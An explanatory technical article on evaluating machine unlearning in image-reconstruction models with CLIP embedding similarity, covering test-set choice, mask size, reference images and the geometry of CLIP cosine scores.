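# Measuring forgetting in image reconstruction models with CLIP embedding similarity

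## Unlearning, image reconstruction and CLIP embeddings

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influence it, ideally without retraining from scratch. Most early methods dealt with classifiers, which assign labels to inputs; work on models that generate images came later. Testers can check unlearning in an image model through reconstruction. They hide part of an image, let the model fill the gap, and compare the completed picture with a reference image, such as the original. To compare them, they use CLIP, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The CLIP similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. If similarity drops on the images the model should forget and holds steady on the rest, testers usually interpret the drop as forgetting.

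### Why a model should forget

The best-known motive for unlearning is privacy. European data protection law gives people a "right to be forgotten", and *Machine Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) takes this right as its starting point. Deleting someone's photo from a database is not enough if a network has already trained on it, because the network may have memorised it. Generative models pose a greater privacy risk than classifiers because they can output something close to the training image.

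Copyright and unwanted content are the other common reasons for unlearning. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, list copyrighted works, artistic styles, "not safe for work" material, and mislabelled or outdated data among the things researchers have tried to remove. *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints* (2025) points to the misuse of large text-to-image models to make harmful pictures. *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* (2026) attributes much of the problem to training data collected in large web datasets with imperfect moderation.

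The forget set contains the images or classes that the model should forget, and the retain set contains those on which it should keep its performance. The original model is the model before unlearning, the unlearned model is the model after it, and the retrained model is trained from scratch without the forget set.

Retraining is the obvious remedy, and other methods are judged against it because the retrained model never received the unwanted images. But it takes a lot of computation. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) needed 31 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU-v3 chips to train one large model. An unlearning run by Li and colleagues took about an hour on a server with four NVIDIA A10G graphics processors, or an hour and a half on eight for a diffusion model. The comparison is loose because the chips differ and Li and colleagues used a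 smaller version of the masked autoencoder, but the gap is wide enough to explain the reluctance to retrain for each deletion request.

### Models that complete a masked image

An image-to-image model takes an image as input and outputs another image. The models that matter here take an image with part of it hidden and output a full one, the reconstruction. Li and colleagues write such a model as an encoder E followed by a decoder D:

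h(T(x)) = D(E(T(x)))

Here x is the real image and T is the operation that hides part of it. The encoder turns what remains into a vector of numbers, and the decoder turns that vector into a picture. In the main experiments, T removes a central square of 8 × 8 patches, each 16 × 16 pixels. The hole is 128 × 128 pixels, a quarter of the area of a 256 × 256 image.

These models are convenient for testing because the visible part of the image acts as a prompt for one particular picture. *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* notes that in data unlearning generally, nobody can prompt the model directly for the forget data. *Controllable Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models via ε-Constrained Optimization* (2024) tested the same three families of model as Li and colleagues.

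**Masked autoencoders.** A masked autoencoder cuts the image into square patches and removes a random share of them, typically 75%. The encoder processes only the visible patches. A small decoder receives the encoded patches, plus a placeholder for each missing one, and predicts the missing pixels. Training minimises the mean squared error between predicted and real pixels in the missing patches. When several fillings are possible, the loss is lowest for something like their average, so the reconstructions tend to be blurry.

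**VQ-GAN.** In *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) trained an encoder that converts an image into a grid of vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. The image becomes a short sequence of codebook indices, or tokens, which a decoder turns back into pixels. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish real images from decoded ones, which pushes the decoder towards sharp, realistic output. The model that Li and colleagues label "VQ-GAN" is MAGE, a later design built on these tokens. In *MAGE*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2022), a different group despite the shared surname, hide at least half of the tokens during training and have a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predict the missing ones. MAGE outputs a probability for each possible token and samples from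 these probabilities, so its pictures are more detailed than a masked autoencoder's, and a new random seed fills in the missing parts differently.

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until an image is left. The relevant version here is *Palette* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2021). In training, the developer adds noise to a complete image, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image, the noise level and a masked image that serves as a guide. Palette also fills the hidden region of the guide image with noise. Its output varies from run to run. Saharia and colleagues did not release their code, so Li and colleagues used an open-source reimplementation.

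This randomness limits what comparing images can establish. Two completions of the same masked photo by the same MAGE or Palette model will differ, and their CLIP similarity will usually be below 1 even without unlearning.

### Forgetting as failed reconstruction

In their paper for ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, Li and colleagues propose a working definition. A model has "truly unlearned" an image when it is "unable to faithfully reconstruct the original image" from partial information. They call this the informal version. The formal one concerns distributions of images: on the retain set the unlearned model should produce reconstructions with the same distribution as the original model's, and on the forget set a very different distribution. As an optimisation problem, this means minimising

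KL(R₀ ‖ R) − α · KL(F₀ ‖ F)

R₀ and R are the distributions of retain-set reconstructions from the original and the unlearned model, and F₀ and F are the corresponding distributions for the forget set. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. The positive number α sets the weight of forgetting relative to preservation.

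The second term has no upper limit, so training could increase it indefinitely. Li and colleagues therefore replace it with a fixed target, Gaussian noise. They cite a textbook for the claim that, among distributions with the same mean and covariance as the forget images, the Gaussian is furthest from those images in KL divergence. That cannot hold in general, because the divergence would be zero if the forget images themselves followed that Gaussian. Noise is therefore better seen as a convenient target than as a proven optimum. In practice, they retrain only the encoder, which learns to map masked forget images to where the original encoder maps noise and to leave the embeddings of retain images unchanged.

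The definition is practical because anyone who can feed images to the model can apply it, without a retrained model or access to the weights. But it is incomplete because it doesn't specify how to measure "faithfully" or what threshold to use. Also, a model that outputs noise instead of a picture doesn't behave like a retrained model, which would normally still produce something plausible. Kaiming He and colleagues ran their masked autoencoder on validation images, which it had never trained on, with 80% of the patches hidden. The completions often differed from the originals but made sense as pictures.

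### How CLIP compares two images

CLIP (contrastive language–image pre-training) consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, that output vectors of the same dimension. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the pair on 400 million images from the internet, using their captions instead of manual object labels. Each training step takes a batch of N image–caption pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, N² values in all. Training raises the N values for true pairs and lowers the other N² − N.

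The image embedding is the vector that the image network outputs. Training pulls each image's embedding towards the embedding of its caption, so images with similar subjects end up with similar embeddings because their captions are similar. For example, two photos of a goldfish in a bowl end up close together because both captions mention a goldfish and a bowl. Training does much less to make embeddings reflect details that captions rarely mention, so CLIP can miss differences that are obvious to people.

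"CLIP" now refers to a family of models. Other groups have reproduced the training on other datasets, as *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) describes. One reproduction, OpenCLIP, was trained on the public LAION collection. Li and colleagues used a ViT-H-14 model, which Radford and colleagues did not train, so it presumably came from one of these reproductions. A score should always be reported with the exact CLIP model used, since two models can give different scores for the same pair of images.

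For two embeddings u and v, cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It runs from −1 to 1, and vectors that point the same way score 1. Software often scales embeddings to length 1 first, so that the cosine is simply the dot product. In that case it also fixes the ordinary straight-line distance between them:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u · v) = 2 − 2cos(u, v)

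A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a squared distance of 0.2 and a distance of about 0.45. At a cosine of 0.7, the squared distance is 0.6 and the distance is about 0.77. For a single pair of images, cosine and distance carry the same information, since one rises as the other falls.

Some papers cause confusion by reporting a cosine similarity and calling it a distance. Li and colleagues use the term "CLIP embedding distance" in their main text, but they explain in the appendix that they compute cosine similarity, and in their tables they mark lower values on the forget set as better. If these values were distances, lower values would mean less forgetting. The similarly named CLIP score compares an image with a text instead of a second image.

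### FID and inception score

Papers on unlearning usually report two older measures alongside CLIP similarity. Both rely on a pretrained image classifier, commonly Inception-v3.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images. The tester runs every image through the classifier, collects the internal features, and summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features. FID is then

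‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower means more alike. Li and colleagues measure FID between reconstructions and real images, and want it to stay low on the retain set and rise on the forget set.

The inception score (IS) needs no reference image. It is the exponential of the average KL divergence between a classifier's label probabilities for each image and its label probabilities averaged over the set. A set scores high if the classifier gives one label a high probability for each image and the images fall into many classes. Noise scores low, so Li and colleagues count a lower inception score on the forget set as a success.

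FID and IS do not track individual images. If a model returned all the right reconstructions in the wrong order, giving image 1 the completion that belongs to image 2 and so on, neither score would change. CLIP similarity would change, because the tester computes it for each pair of images and then averages the results. It is therefore the only one of the three measures that can assess whether the model restored a given picture, though only as finely as CLIP embeddings allow.

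### Class knowledge, memorised detail and what stays in the weights

A claim that a model "forgot" some images can mean that it lost class knowledge or that it lost memorised content. For example, suppose a model is given a photo of a golden retriever on a beach with the dog's head hidden. A model that has trained on many other dogs will draw a golden retriever's head there using class knowledge, which does not depend on having trained on this photo. If the model also restores the chipped name tag on the collar, which cannot be inferred from the visible part, it is reproducing memorised content, meaning detail of a particular training image that it can reproduce because it was trained on that image.

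Triantafillou and colleagues make the difference precise with a memorisation score that Vitaly Feldman proposed in 2020. For a classifier and a training example, the score is

P(correct label | trained with the example) − P(correct label | trained without it)

where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. A cat that someone has mislabelled as a chair scores high, since no model would call it a chair without having trained on that very label. A typical cat scores near zero. The same subtraction carries over to reconstruction if "correct label" becomes "correct filling of the hidden region": the golden retriever's head would score low and the name tag high.

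They argue that the word "unlearning" covers two separate goals. One is to undo the effect of specific examples, which they call untraining and which fits a privacy request. The other is to remove the whole concept that the examples represent, such as a class or a style. In their example, the forget set contains one star and two circles. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises the circles but fails on the star, because the remaining training data contains many circles and few stars. If the forget set contains only examples with very low memorisation scores, the correct way to untrain them is to leave the model unchanged. A test that requires a drop in similarity would then fail a model that needed no change.

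Papers often use the terms "data unlearning" and "class unlearning", as *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* does. Triantafillou and colleagues object that these terms leave it unclear whether they describe the procedure's input or its output. The experiments of Li and colleagues show why that matters. Li and colleagues want to protect the privacy of individuals, but their forget sets are whole categories, either 100 random classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, or 50 classes of Places-365, a collection of scenes. They also tested on validation images, which the original model had never trained on and so could not have memorised. A fall in similarity on those images is good evidence that the model lost its ability to complete pictures of the class, but at best indirect evidence about memorised detail.

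Information left in the weights is harder to detect, because a reconstruction test measures only how the model responds to the masked images it is given. A model can stop producing a picture while its parameters still hold enough to recover it, so researchers distinguish deleting knowledge from suppressing it. The method of Li and colleagues, for example, could suppress knowledge without deleting it. It changes the encoder but not the decoder, so anything the decoder had stored about the forget images is still in the model, even when every reconstruction comes out as noise.

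## Choosing the test images, the mask and the reference image

A reconstruction score depends on which images the tester picks, what the mask hides and which reference image the output is compared with. These choices can change the score more than unlearning does. When Li and colleagues shrank the central hole from 8 × 8 patches to 4 × 4, the original masked autoencoder's CLIP similarity on the forget set rose from 0.71 to 0.87. With the 8 × 8 hole, unlearning lowered it only from 0.71 to 0.67.

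### Held-out images and training images

All three original models were trained on the full training set of ImageNet or Places-365. For unlearning, Li and colleagues used 100 training images per class for MAGE and the masked autoencoder, and 5,000 per class for the diffusion model. They then scored 5,000 validation images from the forgotten classes and 5,000 from the retained ones. Each set of 5,000 had 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes, or 100 images from each of 50 Places-365 classes.

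This is a sensible choice for class unlearning. The run adjusts the encoder on a small sample of images, so a drop on those images could be specific to them. A drop on photos the run never used means the change has spread to the class.

But a held-out image can't show whether the model memorised a training image. Take the training photo of the golden retriever with the chipped name tag. Filling the holes in other golden retriever photos doesn't involve that tag, so the score will be the same whether or not the model can still restore the tag. (Near-duplicates are an exception: if the held-out set contains a second shot of the same dog, memorised content can leak into the score.)

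A test that relies on held-out images could therefore pass a model that draws noise for every new golden retriever but still restores the tag, and fail one that can no longer restore the tag but still draws good golden retrievers, even though the dog's owner asked for that behavior.

ImageNet has about 1,300 training images for most classes, so a run that uses 100 images from a class leaves out more than 90% of them. The original model also trained on the omitted images and may have memorised some of them. If the purpose is to protect everyone who appears in a forgotten class, the omitted images are the most important to test, and a validation set contains none of them.

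In *Controllable Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models via ε-Constrained Optimization*, Feng, Li and colleagues followed a similar plan. For each ImageNet class, they used 100 images for unlearning and 50 for testing. For each Places-365 class, they used 5,000 and 500. They call the test images "validation" images but don't say whether these came from the datasets' official validation sets. At least 400 of the 500 Places-365 test images per class must have come from elsewhere, because the official validation set has only 100 per class. If those came from the training set, the original model had already trained on them, and the scores mix class knowledge with any memorised content.

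A tester who wants to separate the two needs several groups of images:

| Images | Original model trained on them | Unlearning run used them | What a drop in similarity suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten classes, in the run | Yes | Yes | Loss of class knowledge, memorised content or both |
| Forgotten classes, left out of the run | Yes | No | The same, and the loss extends beyond the run's own images |
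| Forgotten classes, held out | No | No | Loss of class knowledge |
| Retained classes, training and held out | Yes / no | Some / no | Unwanted damage |

The useful quantity is the gap between the average score on training images and the average score on held-out images of the same classes. Before unlearning, the gap estimates how much the model gains from having trained on those particular pictures. Afterwards, it shows how much of that advantage is left. With invented numbers:

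| Model | Training images | Held-out images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Unlearned, lost class knowledge and memorised content | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Unlearned, lost memorised content only | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Unlearned, lost class knowledge only | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |

If the tester used only held-out images, they couldn't distinguish the model that lost everything from the one that lost only class knowledge, since both score 0.66. The model that lost only memorised content would appear to have forgotten nothing.

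The gap is an average, though, so it can miss memorisation of a few images. If the model memorised one training image in a hundred and gains 0.2 on each of those, the average rises by only 0.002. Individual scores are also worth checking, especially for training images that the original model restored unusually well. The gap also closes when the unlearned model outputs noise for every image, even though the memorised content may still be in the weights. And because the gap compares groups, it can't isolate the effect of one particular photo, which has no held-out equivalent. Measuring that effect requires a model trained without the photo.

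Another approach is to add a mark to the training images that the model could not have learned elsewhere. In *Realistic Image-to-Image Machine Unlearning via Decoupling and Knowledge Retention*, Varshney and Torra (2025) point out that earlier work on image-to-image models dealt with whole classes or datasets, not individual samples. To check their own method, they put a "+++" mark in the centre of the forget images, fine-tuned the model on these altered copies, ran the unlearning, and checked whether the mark still appeared in the reconstructions. In their sample-level experiments, they unlearned between 20% and 75% of the images in two classes of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny labelled images.

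A planted mark has a clear advantage over a similarity score, because the visible part of a photo gives no hint of it. But Varshney and Torra used the same mark in all the forget images, so a model could learn to draw plus signs on pictures like these without memorising any single picture. Giving each image its own random mark would test memorisation more directly. Both versions require the tester to train the model on altered images before unlearning, so neither can be used to audit a finished model.

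Scores from different test sets are hard to compare. For their ablation study, which varied the settings of their method, Li and colleagues used a smaller set of 5 validation images per class, or 500 in all. With the same 8 × 8 hole and the same default setting, the unlearned MAGE scored 0.74 on retained classes in the main results and 0.65 in the ablation, while the masked autoencoder scored 0.72 in the main results and 0.80 in the ablation. Sample size can't plausibly explain these differences. Even if individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of 500 independent scores would have a standard error of about 0.007. Something else must have differed between the two evaluations, but Li and colleagues don't say what.

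### How much the mask hides

A central crop of k × k patches, each 16 pixels wide, hides a share of (16k / s)² of a square image with sides of s pixels. Li and colleagues ran MAGE and the diffusion model at 256 pixels and the masked autoencoder at 224, so the same crop hides different shares:

| Central crop | Hole in pixels | Share hidden at 256 pixels | Share hidden at 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
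| 8 × 8 patches | 128 × 128 | 25% | 32.7% |
| 4 × 4 patches | 64 × 64 | 6.25% | 8.2% |

Li and colleagues list a resolution of 224 pixels in their training settings, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches per image. But the caption to their masked autoencoder results equates 128 hidden patches out of 256 with a 50% mask, which is only right for a 256-pixel image. The two figures can't both apply to the same images. If 224 is correct, the masked autoencoder had to fill in 65% of each picture, while the other two models had to fill in a quarter. That difference alone makes it risky to compare the three models' scores.

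Feng and colleagues report "center cropping 50%" without saying whether they mean half the area or half the side length. Half the side length is more likely. It gives a hole of 8 × 8 patches at 256 pixels and 7 × 7 at 224, hiding 25% of the image in both cases. Half the area would need a hole about 181 pixels wide at 256 or 158 at 224, and neither is a whole number of patches.

Two masks with the same area can also differ greatly in difficulty. Saharia and colleagues tested their diffusion model with irregular free-form masks that covered 20–30% of the image, and with a 128 × 128 central square, which covers 25%. They measured the distance between each output and the original photo in the feature space of an image classifier. On ImageNet, the average distance was 27.6 for the free-form masks and 59.5 for the square. On Places2, a collection of scenes, it was 35.0 for the free-form masks and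 57.3 for the square. A thin or scattered mask leaves visible pixels close to every hidden one, so the model can continue nearby edges and textures. The model has less nearby information for the middle of a solid square, and the square often covers the main subject.

For an unlearning test, the mask has to hide enough of the image that the model must rely on what it learned. A model can fill a small hole mostly from the surroundings, so it can still score well after forgetting a great deal. Li and colleagues' diffusion model lost 0.08 on the forget set with the 4 × 4 hole and 0.20 with the 8 × 8 hole. Feng and colleagues also found that different degrees of unlearning were easier to see with larger crops. But if nearly all the image is missing, the original model can't restore it either, so unlearning can't lower the score much. A tester can find a reasonable size by scoring the original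 model with several hole sizes and choosing one where it still does clearly better than guessing.

Where the mask should go depends on what is being tested. A central square suits a test of class knowledge, since photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. To test for memorised content, the mask should cover a detail that can't be inferred from the rest of the picture, such as the name tag, and a fixed central mask will cover one only by luck. Li and colleagues also tried extending images in each of the four directions, redrawing everything around the centre, and filling in random masks. Random masks are the fairest test of a masked autoencoder's usual ability, because it was trained on them and a solid hole is less like its training task.

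### Visible pixels in the output

A model that fills in a hole may also redraw the rest of the picture. Before scoring, the tester can leave this output as it is or paste the real pixels back over the visible region:

scored image = M × output + (1 − M) × real image

Here M is 1 in the hidden region and 0 elsewhere. At 256 pixels, pasting makes 75% of the scored image identical to the real one with the 8 × 8 hole, and almost 94% with the 4 × 4 hole. CLIP embeds the whole picture, so these shared pixels make the two embeddings more similar whatever the model put in the hole. For example, a beach photo with a square of noise in the middle still looks a lot like the original photo. The similarity will usually be far above that of two unrelated photos, though it needn't equal the fraction of matching pixels, because the embedding isn't an average over pixels.

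Pasting thus compresses the scale, so a modest drop in similarity can correspond to a complete failure to fill the hole. Without pasting, the unlearned encoder of Li and colleagues can turn the whole output into noise, including the parts of the image that the model was shown. Some of the drop then comes from the failure to copy those parts, which has little to do with the hidden content.

It would help to know which version the published scores use. *Gradpaint* (2023) states that inpainting aims to match the input exactly outside the hole, and it adds a correction to a diffusion model for that purpose. Saharia and colleagues compute their inpainting loss on hidden pixels only and keep the visible region fixed while the model generates. Li and colleagues used a reimplementation of this model, so their diffusion scores probably include real visible pixels.

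The other two models aren't designed to copy pixels. A masked autoencoder isn't trained to match the visible patches. Kaiming He and colleagues say that its output is worse there and that one can lay the real patches over it. MAGE turns the image into tokens and back, which alters the visible region slightly. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that works on compressed images, has the same problem. In the forum thread *[Stable Diffusion] Error in "In Painting" pipeline*, a user complained that faces outside the mask came out a little distorted and suggested mixing the original pixels back in.

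Li and colleagues don't say whether they pasted visible pixels for these two models. Their scores weakly suggest that they did for the diffusion model but not for MAGE. With the small hole, the original MAGE scored only 0.84 to 0.85, which seems low if 94% of each picture was identical to the reference, while the diffusion model scored 0.93 to 0.96. However, the two models worked on different datasets, which could also explain the gap. Pasting or a smaller hole might also help explain why the original masked autoencoder scores 0.88 in Feng and colleagues' results but only 0.71 to 0.73 in those of Li and colleagues.

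Instead of scoring the whole image, the tester can score only the hidden region. The tester cuts the hole out of the reconstruction and the reference image, enlarges both pieces to CLIP's input size, and compares them. No visible pixels enter the score, so noise in the hole should lower it much more than it lowers a whole-image score. The drawback is that the cut-out piece is an odd input for CLIP. A 64-pixel square from a dog photo may contain only fur, and enlarging it adds blur. CLIP may also fail to recognise an object that it would easily recognise with the rest of the scene. The method doesn't work for scattered masks, which leave no single region to cut out. Painting the visible patches grey in both pictures doesn't help, because the identical grey areas raise the similarity again.

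Li and colleagues ran one experiment that removes the visible pixels in a different way. They took MAGE's completed pictures, kept only the central 8 × 8 patches that it had filled in, and had the original MAGE draw a new outer part. On the forget set, the resulting pictures scored 0.28 when the unlearned model had filled the centre and 0.49 when the original model had. On the retain set, the score was 0.37 in both cases. All these scores are low because the original model had to draw three quarters of each picture from a generated centre. Still, the difference on the forget set shows that the unlearned model's centre gave the original model much less usable information, and the photo's real surroundings can't have influenced that result.

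It makes sense to report both scores when the hole is a solid block. The whole-image score allows comparison with published work, and the hidden-region score indicates how much of the whole-image score came from pixels the model didn't have to produce.

### Two descriptions of the reference image

Li and colleagues describe their reference image in two ways. In the main text, they say they compare generated images with real images. In the appendix, they say they embed "each reconstructed image from the original model and unlearned model" and take the cosine similarity of these embeddings, without mentioning real images. Read literally, the appendix method compares the two models' outputs with each other.

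The published scores are consistent with the main text. They include a row for the original model, which would compare the model with itself if the reference were the original model's own reconstruction. A masked autoencoder is deterministic, so the same photo with the same central hole would give the same output, and the similarity would be exactly 1. The reported similarity is 0.73 on the retain set and 0.71 on the forget set. The scores for MAGE and the diffusion model are weaker evidence, because two runs of either model can differ.

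Li and colleagues also used the real images, along with the unlearned model's outputs, when they plotted CLIP embeddings to see which pictures ended up close together. Feng and colleagues, who say they follow Li and colleagues, compare generated images with the real ones. So in the appendix, Li and colleagues probably mean that they embedded both models' reconstructions and compared each with the real photo, but left the photo out of the sentence.

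The code should show which two sets of images go into the cosine calculation, and whether the program pastes the visible pixels back first. Li and colleagues give an address for their repository, but according to an undated comment on the paper's Hugging Face page, it was still private, pending a compliance review.

Similarity to the real image measures how well a model restored the photo, while similarity to the original model's reconstruction measures how much unlearning changed the output. A large change does not necessarily make the output worse. If the original model filled a hole badly, the unlearned model could score low against that reconstruction by drawing something closer to the photo.

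Other references are possible. Varshney and Torra computed FID against a retrained model's outputs in their CIFAR-10 experiment, and against the outputs of the model they had trained on marked images in their ImageNet experiment. On the forget set, a low FID against the retrained model counts as success, as does a high FID against the marked model. Readers therefore can't interpret a score, or even tell whether higher or lower is better, unless the reference is named.

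### Why one reference does not determine the other

A reader can't work out precisely how similar the two models' outputs are to each other from their similarities to the photo. Even if the original model's output is close to the photo and the unlearned model's is further away, the published numbers allow a wide range of similarities between the two outputs.

Take the CLIP embeddings of three pictures and scale each to length 1: r for the real image, o for the original model's reconstruction and u for the unlearned model's. Let x = r · o and y = r · u be the two models' similarities to the real image. The unknown is z = o · u, their similarity to each other. Each reconstruction's embedding splits into a part that points along r and a part at right angles to it:

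o = x r + √(1 − x²) a

u = y r + √(1 − y²) b

Here a and b are vectors of length 1 at right angles to r. They describe the direction in which each reconstruction departs from the photo. Multiplying out gives

z = xy + √((1 − x²)(1 − y²)) (a · b)

The scores x and y contain no information about a · b, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. So all we know is that z lies within

xy ± √((1 − x²)(1 − y²))

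For the diffusion model with the 8 × 8 hole, Li and colleagues report forget-set similarities of 0.89 before unlearning and 0.69 after. Their product is 0.61 and the square root is 0.33, so the similarity between the two models' outputs could be anything from 0.28 to 0.94. The original model's reconstruction is about 27° from the photo and the unlearned model's is about 46° from it, so the two are 19° apart if they depart from the photo in the same direction and 73° apart if they depart in opposite directions.

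For the masked autoencoder, the scores of 0.71 and 0.67 allow the similarity between the two reconstructions to be anywhere from −0.05 to almost 1. Real pairs are unlikely to reach the bottom of these ranges, because both models start from the same visible pixels and may make similar mistakes. But we can't tell from x and y how far above the bottom a pair is.

This calculation treats 0.89 and 0.69 as values for a single image, but they are averages over 5,000 images. The bound still holds for averages if all three cover the same images. We can join the embeddings of all N real images end to end into one long vector and divide it by √N, then do the same for each model's reconstructions. Each resulting vector has length 1, and the cosine between any two equals the average of the N individual cosines. The single-image geometry therefore applies to the averages, but individual images can fall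 outside the resulting range.

A close match with the original model's outputs also doesn't guarantee that the restored pictures are equally faithful to the real photos. Suppose an unlearned model's outputs on the retain set have a similarity of 0.95 to the original model's, and the original model's outputs have a similarity of 0.75 to the real photos. By the same formula, the unlearned model's similarity to the photos could be anywhere between 0.51 and 0.92.

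The two references coincide only when the original model restores the photo perfectly, because x = 1 makes z equal to y. In their theory, Li and colleagues assume that the original model's output is approximately equal to the real image. The choice of reference would then matter little, which may explain why the paper contains both descriptions. But their original models scored between 0.71 and 0.96, so the assumption is too strong for the tests they ran.

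The real image is the best main reference, since the working definition of unlearning concerns whether the model can restore it. The tester needs permission to keep the photo, which can be awkward after a deletion request. Comparing the two models' outputs with each other as well takes only one more dot product per picture, because the embeddings already exist. On the retain set, this comparison can detect changes that similarity to the photo misses, such as when the model fills the hole differently but no less faithfully. For MAGE and the diffusion model, random sampling will cause part of any difference, so the tester also needs to know how similar two runs of the unchanged model are.

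## Computing the score and its controls

Once the tester has fixed the images, the mask and the reference, computing the score takes a few lines of code. Interpreting it is harder. Depending on the CLIP model and the mask, a cosine of 0.69 could come from a reconstruction model that still fills the hole fairly well or from one that fills it with noise.

### The computation step by step

These steps use the real photo as the reference image.

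1. Crop and resize each photo to the generative model's input size, then apply the mask.
2. Run the original and the unlearned model on each masked image with the same random seed, and repeat with several seeds. A masked autoencoder needs only one run, since its output doesn't vary.
3. Treat the visible region the same way in every output: paste the real pixels back everywhere or nowhere. Save the pictures in a lossless format.
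4. Undo the generative model's own pixel scaling. Resize all outputs and photos to CLIP's input size, and normalise the colour channels with the values that belong to that CLIP model.
5. Compute the image embedding of each picture and divide it by its length.
6. Take the dot product of each output's embedding with that of its own photo. This is the cosine.
7. Average over the seeds for each image, then over the images, separately for the forget set and the retain set. Keep the individual scores.

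With a shared seed, both models start from the same noise or make the same random draws, so less of the difference between their outputs is due to chance. Chance still has some effect because the two runs diverge once the models' predictions differ.

The order of steps 6 and 7 matters because averaging the embeddings before taking a single cosine would give almost any two large, varied sets of photos a score close to 1. Averaging cancels whatever distinguishes one picture from another. Two checks catch many coding errors. A photo must score 1 against itself, and reconstructions must score much lower against randomly chosen photos than against their own originals.

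Li and colleagues used the ViT-H-14 model and report no floor, repeated seeds or confidence intervals. Their averages therefore don't show how far the score could have dropped or how much of the drop could be due to chance.

### Why scores from different CLIP models don't compare

In a name like ViT-H-14, "ViT" stands for vision transformer, the letter gives the size (base, large or huge), and the number is the width of an image patch in pixels. *BLIP-Diffusion* (2023), a paper on generating pictures of a given subject, used the much smaller ViT-B/32 for its image-to-image score. A score of 0.8 from one model doesn't indicate the same degree of similarity as 0.8 from the other.

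CLIP's training procedure divides each image–caption cosine by a small number, the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities. The temperature ends up at 0.01, so a caption whose cosine is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times the probability. Only differences between these cosines affect the training loss, so adding 0.3 to all of them in a batch would leave it unchanged. The loss doesn't include image-to-image cosines, so training doesn't fix a zero point for them, and each model ends up with its own scale.

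*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) compares six encoders, including two ViT-B/32 models trained on different data: OpenAI's original CLIP and an OpenCLIP version. On a sample of LAION, the two models matched images with their captions with 97% and 98% accuracy. Yet the distance between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding was 0.72 in OpenAI's model and 0.51 in the OpenCLIP model. Models with similar accuracy can therefore arrange their embeddings quite differently, though this result doesn't show how far image-to-image scores would shift. *CLIPScore* (2021), which compares images with captions using ViT-B/32, also warned that larger CLIP models might produce a different distribution of cosines.

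There is some evidence on the other side. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) used two models, ViT-B/16+ and ViT-L-14, to find the nearest neighbours of test images in ImageNet's training set. The two models' similarities correlated strongly and had nearly the same distribution. But nearest neighbours are close matches by definition, so this is weak evidence about where each model places unrelated images.

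Rankings may carry over between CLIP models better than raw scores, because shifting or stretching the whole scale changes every method's score but not their order. It is therefore reasonable to check whether one unlearning method beats another under two different CLIP models, but not to subtract a score computed with one model from a score computed with the other.

Resolution and preprocessing also affect the score, even with identical CLIP weights. Suppose a 256-pixel picture has a 128-pixel hole. If the software shrinks the whole picture to 224 pixels, the hole still covers 25% of what CLIP receives. If it crops to the central 224 pixels instead, the hole covers 33%, because the crop removes only visible pixels. A published score should therefore come with the model name, input size, crop and resizing filter.

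### Why unrelated images score well above zero

The vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a dot product of 9 and each has length √10, so their cosine is 9/10 = 0.9. The parts that differ, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), have a cosine of 0, so the high score comes entirely from the large first coordinate that the vectors share. When the differing parts point in opposite directions, as in (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0), the cosine is still 0.8.

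CLIP's image embeddings also share a large component. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used CLIP's vision transformer to embed 5,000 photos of everyday scenes from MSCOCO, and computed the cosine of every pair. Most pairs show unrelated scenes, but the average cosine was 0.47 and the minimum was 0.05. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have a cosine within about 0.09 of zero 95% of the time, so the embeddings occupy only a narrow cone of the space. Forgotten images will therefore probably never score near 0, let alone −1, which *ASCIIBench* (2025) describes as "completely different".

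Liang and colleagues found the same effect with pure noise as input and in networks with random weights, so CLIP's training isn't the root cause. The cone was even narrower with random weights, and an untrained ResNet, another type of image network, gave an average cosine of 0.99. They attribute the effect largely to the nonlinear functions between a network's layers. For one common function, which sets negative values to zero, they prove that a random layer usually reduces the angle between two vectors that aren't already too close.

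Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, describe the embeddings as a shell whose centre lies away from the origin. For ViT-B/32 on MSCOCO, the length of the mean image embedding m is 0.94 times the typical spread σ around it. If we treat each embedding as m plus an independent deviation, the average cosine of two unrelated images is roughly

‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + ‖σ‖²) = 0.94² / (0.94² + 1) ≈ 0.47

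which agrees with the average that Liang and colleagues measured directly.

The baseline also varies from image to image. Levi and Gilboa define an image's conformity as its average cosine with all the other images in a set. Common scenes have higher conformity than unusual ones, and pictures from two text-to-image models, GLIDE and unCLIP, had higher conformity than real photos. A bland filling could therefore raise a reconstruction's score without resembling the hidden content, because bland pictures have higher cosines with other images on average.

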